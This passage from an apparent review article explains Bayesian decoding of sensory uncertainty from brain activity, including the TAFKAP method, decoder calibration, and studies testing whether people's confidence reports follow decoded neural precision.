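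The error varies from trial to trial, so widening all the distributions equally can't fix it. When shared noise happens to raise activity in all the voxels that prefer 45°, the pattern looks just like a strong response to a 45° grating. A decoder that assumes independent noise will produce a narrow distribution around 45° on exactly the trials where noise has made its estimate inaccurate.

van Bergen and Jehee measured the effect in simulations, where they could calculate the true posterior. They simulated ten observers with 500 voxels and 1,000 trials each. Half of the correlated noise affected voxels with similar tuning, and the other half affected voxels in an arbitrary pattern. A decoder that ignored all correlations still estimated the angle fairly well (r = 0.61), but its widths had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the true widths. Modelling the arbitrary correlations made no significant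 difference. Modelling the correlations between similarly tuned voxels raised the figure to about 0.8, even though this decoder still ignored half of the correlated noise. The simulated decoders had the advantage of using the exact tuning curves, which researchers have to estimate in a real experiment.

Real scans have the same kind of noise. In the data from the 18 volunteers, noise correlations were highest between voxels with similar tuning and fell as tuning became less similar. Noise in the tuning estimates could have produced this pattern artificially, so the researchers compared tuning curves estimated from different runs. The pattern was very clear in 13 people and absent in three. It generally remained when the analysis accounted for the distance between voxels, so it can't be explained simply by neighbouring voxels having both similar tuning and similar noise.

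On these scans, the decoder that assumed independence was only somewhat worse at estimating the angle, with a correlation of 0.57 instead of 0.69, but its widths did not reliably predict the size of its errors. A decoder can therefore estimate a stimulus well without giving a good estimate of its uncertainty.

### TAFKAP

The method has another source of error, which is that the weights and covariances are themselves estimates from a few hundred noisy trials. van Bergen and Jehee (2021), in *TAFKAP*, introduced two changes to deal with this. (The name stands for "The Algorithm Formerly Known As Prince", PRINCE being the name they gave the 2015 method in retrospect.)

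One change is to fit the model many times. Each time, the algorithm draws trials at random from the training data, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the original size. It fits the model to this set and decodes the test trial. It does this up to 10,000 times and averages the posteriors. If half of the fitted models give a normal curve centered on 30° and the other half give one centered on 40°, each with a standard deviation of 5°, the average has a standard deviation of 7.1°. The average is wider because models that fit the training data about equally well give different estimates.

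The other change gives the noise model more freedom. The raw covariance between voxels in the training data can capture any pattern of correlation, but it is very unreliable with so few trials, and with more voxels than trials the decoder cannot use it at all, because the matrix has no inverse. The 2015 method relied entirely on the simple formula $\Omega_0$ instead. TAFKAP blends the two:

$$\hat\Omega = \lambda\,\Omega_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\Omega_{\text{sample}}$$

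It chooses the value of $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that works best on held-out parts of the training data. Van Bergen and Jehee compared both versions with a support vector machine, a standard decoder that gives a single best estimate without any uncertainty. The scans came from the same 18 people:

| Decoder | Average error | Correlation with the angle shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 method | 17.4° | 0.73 |
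| Support vector machine | 13.5° | 0.82 |
| TAFKAP | 11.1° | 0.88 |

The 2015 method reached 0.73 in the later analysis, compared with 0.69 originally, possibly because the later analysis also removed fluctuations common to the whole visual cortex before decoding. For the best-decoded volunteer, TAFKAP's average error was 5.7°, smaller than the volunteer's own average error of 6.8°.

A decoder can estimate the angle better without estimating its uncertainty better. To compare the decoders' widths fairly, van Bergen and Jehee used each set to predict the same errors. TAFKAP's widths predicted the 2015 method's errors much better than that method's own widths did, and they also better predicted the variability of people's reports.

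Researchers have since applied this kind of decoding to more than the angle of a grating. *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior* uses TAFKAP to decode a direction of motion that people hold in memory. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations* uses a related decoder for the size of a payoff. This decoder assumes that extreme noise values are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

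A single width can summarize some of these distributions poorly. According to *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution in the human visual cortex*, the posterior for a direction of motion has one peak at the true direction and another at the opposite one. If the peaks were narrow and equally high, the standard deviation would be as large as if every direction were equally likely, even though the activity would identify the axis of motion precisely. Entropy would be only one bit higher than for a single peak. But as Walker and colleagues point out in their review, entropy is the same whether two peaks are close together or far apart, and for most purposes an error of 10° matters less than one of 90°.

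### Overconfident decoders

Even if decoded uncertainty ranks trials correctly, its absolute size may be wrong. Recordings of individual neurons are a good test because they avoid scanner noise. In *Calibrating Bayesian decoders of neural spiking activity*, Wei, Tajik Mansouri and colleagues calculated the region that should contain the true value with 95% probability on each trial, and counted how often the value fell inside it. The simplest decoder assumed independent Poisson noise in each neuron. The best-calibrated one allowed spike-count variance to exceed the mean and included a fluctuation shared by the whole population.

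| Recording | Decoded variable | Simplest decoder | Best-calibrated decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex | Direction of reach | 70% | 81% |
| Monkey V1 | Direction of a moving grating | 51% | 82% |
| Several mouse brain areas | Which of 118 images | 31% | 86% |

All of these figures should be 95%. Adding neurons made the decoders more accurate but also more overconfident, as expected if they treated noise shared between neurons as independent evidence from each one.

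A simple correction is to raise the posterior to a power $h$ and rescale it so the probabilities sum to one. For a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the new standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{h}$, so $h = 1/4$ doubles the width. In a fourth recording, from the hippocampus of a running rat, 95% regions from the simplest decoder contained the rat's true position only 48% of the time before the correction and 91% of the time after it.

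The correction doesn't change the most probable value, and if the distributions are normal, it doesn't change how trials rank by uncertainty either. Overconfidence is therefore not a serious problem for studies that only test whether a person's errors or ratings follow decoded uncertainty from trial to trial. In Wei and colleagues' recordings, distribution width predicted error within each dataset, with or without the correction. In the mouse data, the odds of identifying the right image fell by about a quarter with each additional bit of entropy.

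Comparisons between people or between brain areas are riskier. The right value of $h$ depends on the decoder and on the number and choice of neurons, so a distribution could be narrower in one area just because the decoder overcounted the evidence there. Wei and colleagues studied spikes, but the same risk exists with voxels, because a simple covariance formula will miss some of the noise that voxels share. A decoded standard deviation of 10° does not necessarily mean that the person's brain represents the angle to within 10°.

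### Noise or tuning width?

A related technique, the inverted encoding model, starts from the same weighted sum of tuned populations. After estimating the weights, it uses them to estimate each population's activity from a new pattern of voxel responses, producing a curve of activity against preferred angle. Researchers have often interpreted a narrower curve as a sign that neurons are more sharply tuned.

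Liu, Cable and Gardner challenged this interpretation in 2018, in *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width*. When they lowered the contrast of a grating, the curve became broader. But recordings from single neurons show that contrast has little effect on how sharply neurons are tuned to angle. A simulation with fixed tuning and a weaker signal reproduced the broader curve, so researchers can't tell from the curve's width whether tuning changed or the signal weakened relative to the noise.

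The method of van Bergen and colleagues avoids this mistake because it doesn't treat the width of the posterior as a measure of tuning. Precision depends on both tuning and noise. In the simple spike-count code described earlier, a population with a tuning width of 20° that fires 16 spikes is exactly as precise as one with a width of 40° that fires 64, so a decoder of precision should give the same result for both. When decoded uncertainty rises, the researcher therefore can't tell from the width of the posterior alone what changed in the neurons.

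### Whose uncertainty is it?

Strictly speaking, the decoder's posterior describes an experimenter's uncertainty about what was on the screen, given only the scan. Its width therefore depends on scanner quality and the amount of training data. TAFKAP also averages over fitted models, which adds the experimenter's uncertainty about the voxels' tuning, and this is separate from the volunteer's uncertainty about the grating.

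This kind of calculation is possible with any noisy signal that carries information about a stimulus. An engineer could use the pixel values from a camera to compute a posterior distribution over the angle of a line, and the distribution would be wider in dim light. This would not show that the camera represents its own uncertainty, because no part of the camera has to compute or use a probability.

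Lange, Shivkumar, Chattoraj and Haefner (2023) develop this distinction in *Bayesian encoding and decoding as distinct perspectives on neural coding*. In Bayesian decoding, neural activity is the evidence from which an observer, such as an experimenter or another part of the brain, could infer the stimulus, $p(s \mid r)$. In Bayesian encoding, the evidence is the image that reaches the eye. The brain has an internal model of what causes such images, and neural activity represents the resulting posterior over those causes, $p(x \mid \text{image})$. The causes $x$ need not be the variable the experimenter chose. They might be the strengths of many small edges, as in the sampling model of V1. The brain's prior over them need not be flat.

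These distributions can differ greatly in width. For example, a blurred image could show a line at either 30° or 60°, and a brain could represent both possibilities as equally likely with a perfectly reliable pattern of activity. An experimenter who had seen that pattern before could identify the image with certainty. The distribution the brain represents would still be wide, as it should be, because the image is ambiguous.

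The two perspectives can both be true of the same neurons. For example, a downstream area can use spike counts produced by a sampling process as evidence to infer the stimulus. But because the perspectives are distinct, decoding a posterior from V1 is not enough to show that V1 represents one.

### Criteria for a representation of uncertainty

Walker and colleagues set out four criteria that such support could meet, and compare two ways of studying the question, which they call correlational and code-driven. In the correlational approach, researchers start from an outside estimate of uncertainty and search the brain for activity that goes with it. In one example, a study by Vilares and colleagues, people estimated the centre of a cloud of dots that was either tightly packed or widely scattered. The researchers searched the whole brain for voxels whose activity differed between the two, and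 found some in early visual cortex. In the code-driven approach, which includes the 2015 method, researchers start from assumptions about how neurons represent the stimulus and derive the uncertainty from the neurons' activity.

A neural measure has **sensitivity** if it changes when uncertainty changes, as the decoded width does. In *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, people judged gratings with contrasts of 1%, 5% and 10%, and decoded uncertainty was reliably greater at lower contrast. Decoded uncertainty is also greater for oblique gratings than for those close to vertical or horizontal, which people judge more precisely.

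**Specificity** means that the measure still tracks uncertainty when other features are held constant. The 2015 experiment kept contrast constant, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation, but the angle of the grating varied. In the TAFKAP analysis, van Bergen and Jehee subtracted each person's systematic error at each angle before measuring the spread of their reports. This corrects for angles where people err consistently in one direction, but not for angles where their reports are more scattered, so an analysis needs a separate control for the difference between oblique and other angles. Attention is another possible rival, as it was in the monkey experiment, but whether it counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation, because attention could improve judgements by making the representation more precise.

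**Invariance** means that the measure doesn't change with features irrelevant to uncertainty. If activity represents uncertainty as such, a given level of uncertainty should look the same whether it concerns colour or shape. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael and colleagues in which people categorised objects sometimes by shape and sometimes by colour. Some activity tracked uncertainty about whichever feature was relevant, but not about the other. Code-driven studies have rarely tested invariance, and a decoder fitted to angles in V1 is not an obvious way to test it.

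**Functionality** means that the activity affects behaviour in the way a representation of uncertainty should. Decoded uncertainty correlated with people's errors (0.31), and Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex*, that it also correlated with confidence ratings. The link with errors is weaker evidence, because noisier activity in V1 would make anyone's judgements less accurate even if no part of the brain took account of the noise. Evidence that people act on their uncertainty, by lowering their confidence or relying more on other information, is harder to explain unless the brain makes some use of the precision itself.

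Neither kind of correlation shows what causes what. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) hold that calling activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the activity and observing the effect, but not by scanning alone. Walker and colleagues accept that claims about representation are ultimately causal, but state their criteria as statistical relationships because these are what most experiments can measure.

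The approaches also differ in what they can find. A code-driven decoder derives uncertainty from the activity that represents the stimulus, so it would miss an area, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, that represented uncertainty but not the stimulus. A correlational search could find such an area, but it tests thousands of voxels and succeeds if any of them fits. The code-driven prediction is easier to refute because it concerns one quantity in areas chosen beforehand. Geurts and colleagues combined the approaches by first decoding uncertainty from visual cortex and then looking for activity elsewhere that varied with it.

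### Stimulus-trained and report-trained decoders

For research on confidence, the most important property of a decoder is what researchers trained it to predict. All the fMRI decoders described so far are stimulus-trained, meaning that researchers fitted them to the angles, directions or amounts shown. The researchers used people's responses only afterwards, to check whether the responses correlated with the decoded uncertainty. Because the fitting never involved the responses, such a correlation is a real finding about how precision relates to behaviour. The disadvantage is that the correlation will be weak if the assumptions about tuning or noise are wrong, or if the brain bases confidence on some other feature of the activity, even when confidence does depend on activity in that area.

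A report-trained decoder is fitted directly to the confidence reports. It looks for any pattern of activity that distinguishes, say, high ratings from low ones, and will often predict the ratings better, since that is what it was built to do. But it can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with precision. Ratings may go with alertness, with the contrast of the stimulus, with how quickly the person decided, or with preparation of the finger movement that gives the rating. Testing the decoder on new trials guards against chance patterns but not against any of these, because they will be present in the new trials as well. (A report probe fitted to the hidden states of a language model faces a similar problem.)

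The two kinds of decoder can also disagree because confidence in a two-way choice depends partly on distance from the boundary between the options. A decoder trained on confidence reports could predict confidence well from that distance alone. A decoder trained on stimuli produces a full posterior distribution. Researchers can separately calculate its width and the probability on each side of the boundary, then check which the confidence reports follow.

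Researchers still need subjects' reports to find out what the rest of the brain does with sensory activity. In *Sensory population activity reveals downstream confidence computations in the primate visual system*, macaques judged the orientation of ambiguous stimuli and indicated how confident they were, while the researchers recorded from V1. The researchers used decoders to relate the recorded activity to both responses. Choices fit a computation that picks the most likely interpretation of the V1 activity, while confidence fit one that evaluates whether that activity will lead to a reliable decision.

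## Evidence that reported confidence follows decoded precision

If people's confidence comes from how precisely their brain represents what they saw, their confidence ratings should be lower on trials where decoded uncertainty is higher. Geurts and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the decoding method that van Bergen and colleagues introduced in 2015. Over two scanning sessions, 32 volunteers each judged the angles of 440 to 520 gratings, each shown at 10% contrast for 1.5 seconds. Six seconds after a grating disappeared, the volunteer turned a bar to match its angle, then rated their confidence by sliding a dot along a scale that was thin at one end and thick at the other.

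The thick end of the rating scale meant high confidence for some volunteers and low confidence for others, and the scale's position and direction changed at random on each trial. Volunteers therefore could not prepare the finger movements for a high rating while looking at the grating, so activity related to those movements could not create a link between the scans and the ratings.

### Ways to be confident without using precision

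A volunteer could give sensible confidence ratings without any access to precision. People judge oblique lines less accurately than lines close to vertical or horizontal, so a volunteer could give oblique lines low ratings using only a best guess of the angle. Geurts and colleagues therefore compared a model of a Bayesian observer with two rival models of confidence.

We can distinguish these accounts by comparing confidence across trials with the same angle. An observer following a rule about oblique lines would give roughly the same rating on all of these trials, while a Bayesian observer would still be more confident when the representation was more precise.

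People do sometimes rely on such rules. In *Dual strategies in human confidence judgments*, Bertana, Chetverikov and colleagues (2021) asked people to report the angle of a stimulus and their confidence while the amount of noise varied. For a given angle, people were more confident when their reports were more precise, as the Bayesian account predicts. But across angles, the same people were more confident about oblique lines, even though their reports were more precise for lines close to vertical or horizontal.

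In the scanning experiment, the researchers kept contrast constant and added no noise to the gratings, so the volunteers had few visible cues apart from the angle. The most important control was therefore removing the effect of angle in the analysis.

### Ratings and decoded uncertainty in 32 people

Volunteers reported higher confidence when the decoded distribution was narrower. This relation remained when Geurts and colleagues removed the effect of the grating's angle, and it was reasonably stable when they varied the number of voxels. It also lasted well into the delay before the response, when volunteers had to hold the angle in memory. The researchers caution that fMRI is too slow to separate a memory from the perception just before it.

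The Bayesian account predicted this result, but a statistically reliable correlation can be very small. The experiment had about 15,000 trials in total, so even a correlation of 0.017 would pass the usual test for significance. Other trial-by-trial correlations in the same data were about that small. For example, decoded uncertainty rose with the grating's distance from vertical or horizontal, as it should if the decoder measures precision, but the correlation was only 0.025.

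The link between decoded uncertainty and the volunteers' errors was also weak. The researchers sorted each person's trials into ten bins of increasing decoded uncertainty and measured the spread of the person's reports in each bin. Decoded uncertainty and spread had a correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.25). Controlling for the angle of the grating reduced the correlation to 0.099, which only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.047) and had an interval that includes zero (−0.017 to 0.21). Squaring the correlations shows that decoded uncertainty accounted for 1.7% of the variance in spread, or 1.0% with angle controlled, even after averaging over dozens of trials per bin.

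The 2015 experiment had found a correlation of 0.31, but with four bins per person instead of ten. Fewer bins put more trials in each average, which removes more noise and tends to raise the correlation. Geurts, Ling and Jehee (2024), in *Pupil-Linked Arousal Modulates Precision of Stimulus Representation in Cortex*, returned to the recordings from the same 32 people and repeated the check in several ways:

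| Data included | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Without one volunteer who had an extreme value | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Without trials decoded with a standard deviation above 45° | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

All nine correlations are positive, and the researchers call the result fairly robust. But without the extreme volunteer, the correlations for 10 and 15 bins were no longer significant (p = 0.10 and 0.09). The bottom row excludes trials with distributions so wide that they probably reflected scanner noise. Excluding them raised two of the three correlations slightly, which suggests that those trials did not create the effect.

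### Blinks, eye movements and effort

Because blinks and eye movements can disturb both the scan and the view of the grating, confidence could follow decoded uncertainty even if volunteers only remembered having blinked. Geurts and colleagues checked whether such lapses went with lower confidence:

| Measure during the grating | Correlation with confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of gaze from the centre | −0.012 | −0.030 to 0.005 |
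| Blinks | 0.009 | −0.009 to 0.026 |
| Breaks from fixation | 0.005 | −0.012 to 0.022 |
| Average response of V1–V3 | 0.006 | −0.010 to 0.023 |

The average response is a rough check on effort, because activity in these areas tends to rise when people pay attention. None of the correlations differed reliably from zero, so none of these measures had a large effect on confidence. The controls do not rule out small effects, since the interval for gaze, for example, includes a correlation as strong as the 0.025 between decoded uncertainty and angle. But to explain the result, a lapse would have to affect both the ratings and the decoder, and the resulting correlation between them would be smaller than either effect.

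### From visual cortex to a rating

If visual cortex represents precision, another part of the brain has to turn it into a confidence judgement. Activity in such an area should vary with decoded uncertainty and, in the opposite direction, with reported confidence. Geurts and colleagues first searched for brain areas whose activity varied with the uncertainty decoded from visual cortex, then tested whether activity in those areas also varied with confidence. They found patterns consistent with the Bayesian account in the dorsal anterior insula (a region folded beneath the side of the brain), the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (near the front of the brain).

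The results were qualitatively unchanged when the researchers removed the effect of response time, which suggests that these areas don't just respond to the hesitation that often comes with difficult judgements. Although uncertainty goes with low confidence, the areas' relation to each remained when the researchers controlled for the other.

They then tested whether activity in these areas could explain the link between decoded uncertainty in visual cortex and the confidence ratings. When they removed the parts of decoded uncertainty and confidence that each area's activity could predict, the correlation between the two weakened. It did so reliably at several moments in the trial for the insula, the cingulate and the left prefrontal area. These areas may use the precision of the representation in visual cortex to form confidence, but the result could also occur if they reflect a general state,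 such as alertness, that affects both the visual representation and the rating.

The overall response of early visual cortex had no net relation to decoded uncertainty while the grating was being decoded, so decoded uncertainty is unlikely to have simply reflected a weak overall response. The overall response became related to both uncertainty and confidence later, around the start of the response period. Geurts and colleagues attribute this later relation to anticipation or memory, because it came too late to be part of the original perception.

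### Arousal as a possible common cause

In the 2024 paper, Geurts and colleagues asked whether decoded uncertainty varies from trial to trial because of changes in arousal, the body's general alertness. They used pupil size as a sign of arousal because pupils widen when a brainstem system that releases noradrenaline becomes more active.

Pupils were larger when decoded uncertainty was low than when it was high. The difference began just before a cue that came half a second ahead of the grating, so the volunteer's state already differed before the grating appeared. Better optics can't explain the link, because a wider pupil makes the image on the retina slightly worse. Volunteers also reported the angle more precisely when their pupils had widened more.

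Confidence showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Pupils were larger on the most confident third of trials than on the least confident third, starting about half a second after the grating appeared. But from trial to trial, confidence did not reliably correlate with pupil size. It correlated only with how fast the pupil was widening during part of the presentation.

The researchers take this to mean that arousal improves the representation and that confidence then reflects the improvement. But arousal could also raise confidence directly. An alert person might feel surer of everything, and if alertness also made activity in visual cortex more precise, confidence would correlate with decoded uncertainty without depending on it.

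Measured pupil size is far too weakly correlated with decoded uncertainty (0.023 in magnitude) to explain the whole link between decoded uncertainty and confidence as a common cause. If two measures are connected only through a common cause, their correlation is the product of their correlations with that cause. Even if pupil size had a correlation of 0.1 with confidence, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.002 between confidence and decoded uncertainty. But pupil size is an imperfect measure of arousal, so arousal itself could have a larger effect. Attention might fluctuate in the same way, and Geurts and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the two.

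A later experiment manipulated precision by varying the grating's contrast. In the conference poster *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, presented in May 2026, Dai and colleagues report that decoded uncertainty changed with contrast, and that these changes predicted how precisely people judged the grating's angle. Decoded distributions also followed spontaneous changes in how precisely the brain represented the grating. Further analyses suggested that changes in neural gain were responsible. The abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes. It also mentions no confidence ratings, so the poster supports the decoder as a measure of precision but provides no evidence about confidence.

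### Confidence in a memory

People can also be more or less confident about something they no longer see. The preprint *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior* contrasts models in which a memory is a single best value, with no information about its reliability, with models in which it is a whole distribution whose shape represents the uncertainty.

Li, Sprague and colleagues (2021), in *Joint representation of working memory and uncertainty in human cortex*, tested the second idea with a bet. Fourteen people saw a dot for half a second, remembered its position for 12 seconds, and then looked at the place on a ring where they thought it had been. They then set the length of an arc around that place. They earned points only if the arc covered the dot's true position, and a shorter arc earned more. To earn the most points, participants should therefore have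 set a longer arc when their memory was less certain.

The researchers decoded the dot's position from activity between 5.25 and 12 seconds into the delay, using a version of the method close to TAFKAP. They did this separately for ten areas of visual, parietal and frontal cortex. To check that they were decoding a memory and not the lingering response to the dot, they had three people watch a flickering pattern at the same positions without having to remember it. In this condition, the standard deviation of the decoder's errors rose from 71° to 130°, close to what guessing would produce.

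People set longer arcs when decoded uncertainty was higher in V2, the neighbouring visual area V3AB, or the parietal areas IPS0 and IPS1, four of the ten areas tested. Li and colleagues had first removed the effect of the dot's position on arc length, because some people consistently set shorter arcs at positions that were easier to remember. The correlations were small, averaging below 0.15 in every area. V1 and V3 showed no reliable link, although Geurts and colleagues had found one when they pooled both areas with V2.

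Decoded uncertainty was related to people's confidence reports but did not predict their memory errors. In the supplement, Li and colleagues report no significant correlation between decoded uncertainty and the size or spread of errors in any area, either in this experiment or in an earlier one without bets. The bets were related to errors, since people made larger errors when they set longer arcs.

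One explanation is that a single error gives very little information about precision. A person with an imprecise memory can still land close to the right place by luck. Suppose the standard deviation of someone's errors varies from trial to trial by 20% of its average. Even a perfect measure of that standard deviation would have a correlation of only 0.25 with the size of the error. A confidence report doesn't depend on luck in this way, so it can be more closely related to precision than the error is.

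Another explanation is that people based their bets partly on how long they had hesitated. They set longer arcs after slower eye movements, and decoded uncertainty in V3AB and IPS0, two of the four areas linked to the bets, was higher before slower eye movements. If an imprecise memory caused the hesitation, the bets would still be connected to the state of the memory. But the brain would be inferring its uncertainty from its own slowness, without having to read the width of any distribution.

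The direction of errors gives better evidence that the decoder picks up something the brain uses. When the decoder placed the dot too far clockwise on a trial, the person tended to look too far clockwise as well. In the experiment with bets, this held in nine of the ten brain areas. Scanner noise can't explain the match, so the decoder's errors must partly come from activity that also affects memory. However, the match concerns the centre of the decoded distribution, and confidence is supposed to depend on its width.

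Correlations were much larger across people than across trials. People with higher average decoded uncertainty in V1 also had more variable memory reports, with correlations of 0.52 in one experiment and 0.86 in the other. These results are harder to interpret because a restless or inattentive person might both produce noisier scans and remember less. They also don't show that anyone's confidence changes with the precision of a particular memory.

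### Confidence reports from monkeys

*Sensory population activity reveals downstream confidence computations in the primate visual system* (Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, 2025) reports V1 recordings that are free of scanner noise. They come from two macaques that reported high or low confidence in each judgement of orientation. The monkeys almost never misjudged the easiest stimuli, which were 18.2° from the boundary between the two answers for one monkey and 15.0° for the other. They were more accurate when they reported high confidence, even among trials with the same stimulus, so their reports were informative.

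The researchers compared decoders trained on the stimulus with decoders trained on reports. The stimulus-trained decoder's output was uncorrelated with confidence (r = −0.03). In a task with two possible answers, a correlation near zero is compatible with a strong relation, so this result is not necessarily evidence against the account. Confidence should be high when the evidence is strongly clockwise or strongly counterclockwise, and low in between. Any output that increases steadily from one extreme to the other will then have a correlation of about zero with confidence, even if confidence depends entirely on distance from the boundary between the two answers.

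A linear decoder trained on the confidence reports correctly predicted 61.8% of them. A nonlinear decoder, which can learn that opposite patterns of activity both go with high confidence, correctly predicted 65.6%. These percentages are mainly useful for comparing the two decoders, because a decoder can be right often without using any neural activity. For example, if a monkey reported high confidence on 60% of trials, a decoder that always predicted "high" would be right 60% of the time.

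Some of the decoder's success came from differences between stimuli, since easy stimuli produce both distinctive activity and high confidence. When the researchers compared only trials with the same stimulus, discriminability between high- and low-confidence trials fell to 56%, where 50% is chance. V1 activity therefore contained a little information about the coming confidence report that the stimulus could not explain.

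The researchers also artificially changed the gain of the recorded responses, which shifted the decoder's output. Gain affects precision in the spike-count code, so a decoder that had learned to read precision should be sensitive to it. But gain and ratings could also both be higher just because the monkey was more attentive. The manipulation changed the decoder's input, not the monkey's brain activity, so it doesn't show that gain affects the monkey's confidence.

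### How strong is the link?

The link between decoded precision and reported confidence is probably real. Two laboratories found it in separate groups of volunteers, one using confidence ratings about perceived angles and the other using bets on remembered positions. In both, the link remained after the researchers removed the effect of the stimulus. The monkey recordings also indicate that early visual cortex contains some information about confidence beyond what the stimulus explains, although the decoder was trained on the reports and may have used something other than precision. The reason for the link is less certain, because alertness, attention or hesitation could explain at least part of it in each experiment.

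As measured, the link is much too weak to judge a single report. One way to see this is to pick two trials at random and ask how often the one with the more precise representation also received the higher confidence. If both measures are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of size $r$, the answer is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$:

| Size of correlation | Variance explained | More precise trial has higher confidence |
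|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 50.6% of pairs |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53.2% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 59.7% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 70.5% |

The trial-by-trial correlations from the scans fall in or near the top two rows, so using decoded precision to guess which of two confidence ratings was higher would work little better than chance.

As in the 2015 experiment, scanner noise could be hiding a much stronger relation. If a share $q$ of its variance reflects real differences in precision and the rest is unrelated noise, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{q}$:

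| True correlation | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

A measured correlation of 0.03 could therefore come from a true correlation of 0.3 if $q$ is 1%, or 0.04 if $q$ is 50%. Noise in the ratings would lower the measured value further.

The effect of angle gives a rough idea of how noisy the scans are. In the data of Geurts and colleagues, distance from vertical or horizontal correlated at 0.63 with the spread of people's reports across bins, but at only 0.025 with decoded uncertainty on single trials. If angle accounts for a tenth of the real variation in precision from trial to trial, its correlation with real precision would be 0.32. For noise to reduce that to 0.025, $q$, the share of variance in decoded uncertainty that reflects real precision, would have to be about 0.6%. A measured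 correlation of 0.02 with confidence would then correspond to a true one of about 0.25. If angle accounts for only a hundredth of the variation, $q$ would be about 6% and the true correlation with confidence only 0.08. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, because nobody has an independent measure of precision on single trials.

The correction also assumes that the noise is unrelated to confidence. If a lapse of attention both adds noise to the scan and lowers the rating, dividing by $\sqrt{q}$ will magnify the resulting false link along with the real one. Electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in V1, so the 56% figure in monkeys could also understate how much the whole population reveals about confidence.

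## What comes between precision and the reported confidence

Noisy recordings may be only part of the reason decoded precision and reported confidence are so weakly related. After seeing a line, a person has to estimate how precisely they saw it, compare that estimate with their own standard for "high" confidence, and decide what to tell the experimenter. Each step can weaken the relationship, even if the recording is perfect.

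### A noisy estimate of one's own noise

Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2023), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, propose a model with two stages. In the first, the observer compares a noisy measurement with a boundary and chooses, for example, "clockwise" or "counterclockwise". In the second, the observer calculates

$$V_c = \frac{|V_d - C_d|}{\hat\sigma_d}$$

where $V_d$ is the measurement, $C_d$ is the boundary and $\hat\sigma_d$ is the observer's estimate of their own noise. The observer reports high confidence if $V_c$ exceeds a criterion. A rating scale with more levels needs more criteria.

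The ideal observer's confidence in the earlier worked example came from this same ratio of distance to noise, but that observer knew the noise exactly. In this model, the estimate $\hat\sigma_d$ is right on average but varies from trial to trial with standard deviation $\sigma_m$. This spread is the observer's meta-uncertainty, their uncertainty about how uncertain their evidence is.

Suppose two observers both have 5° of noise and report high confidence when $V_c$ is above 1.5. Observer A always knows that the noise is 5°. Observer B's estimates of the noise average 5° but have a standard deviation of 2.5°. The model assumes that these estimates follow a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values. If both observers measure a line at 8° from the boundary, A's $V_c$ is 8/5 = 1.6, so A reports high confidence. B does so only when B's noise estimate is below 8/1.5 = 5.3°, which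 happens 65% of the time.

| Measured distance from boundary | A reports high confidence | B reports high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | never | 0.5% of the time |
| 5° | never | 27% |
| 8° | always | 65% |
| 12° | always | 89% |

A and B have equally precise representations and make equally accurate choices, but B's confidence reports are less informative. A perfect recording of what each saw would predict A's reports exactly but B's only roughly.

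Reported confidence also depends on the criterion. An observer who knew the noise exactly but set the criterion at 2 would report low confidence at 8°, where A reports high confidence. This observer has the same self-knowledge as A but uses the scale differently. Real people differ in similar ways. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (Plate, Govil and colleagues, 2025) describes two participants who were about equally sensitive to the tilt of a grating but reported very different levels of confidence.

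Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested the model on data from 19 people in an experiment reported in Adler and Ma's *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018). They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Dividing by noise improved the AIC for all 19 people, as did letting the noise estimate vary.

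Meta-uncertainty seems to be partly a stable trait. In another dataset, 14 people repeated a task after about a month, and their two meta-uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.78. Among 20 people who judged both gratings and numbers, the correlation between the tasks was 0.64. However, the estimates depend somewhat on how people use the rating scale. When the researchers regrouped the same ratings to make them look more cautious, estimated meta-uncertainty rose by 47% on average, although the median did not change.

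Meta-uncertainty also depends on the task. Someone who faces only one level of noise can learn it and reuse that estimate, but with several levels they have to work out which one applies on each trial. Across six experiments with 160 people in total, meta-uncertainty was higher in the experiments with more noise levels. Boundy-Singer and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence, although the experiments also differed in other ways. The effect of the task may also help explain the weak link in the scanning experiment of Geurts and colleagues, where every grating had the same contrast. Volunteers who assumed that their noise was constant would have missed its spontaneous changes.

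### The dispute over Bayesian confidence

According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, confidence reports depend on the evidence only through the probability that the choice is correct. One person might call any probability above 70% "high" and another any above 90%, but each person should give the same rating to two trials with the same probability.

Adler and Ma tested this with 11 people, who saw tilted gratings or ellipses for a twentieth of a second. They judged which of two categories each one came from and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The images had six levels of clarity. In one task, the angles in the two categories were centred on −4° and 4°, each with a standard deviation of 5°. Because the categories overlap, even a perfectly clear view leaves some doubt. For a measured angle $x$ and noise $\sigma$, the log odds of the categories are

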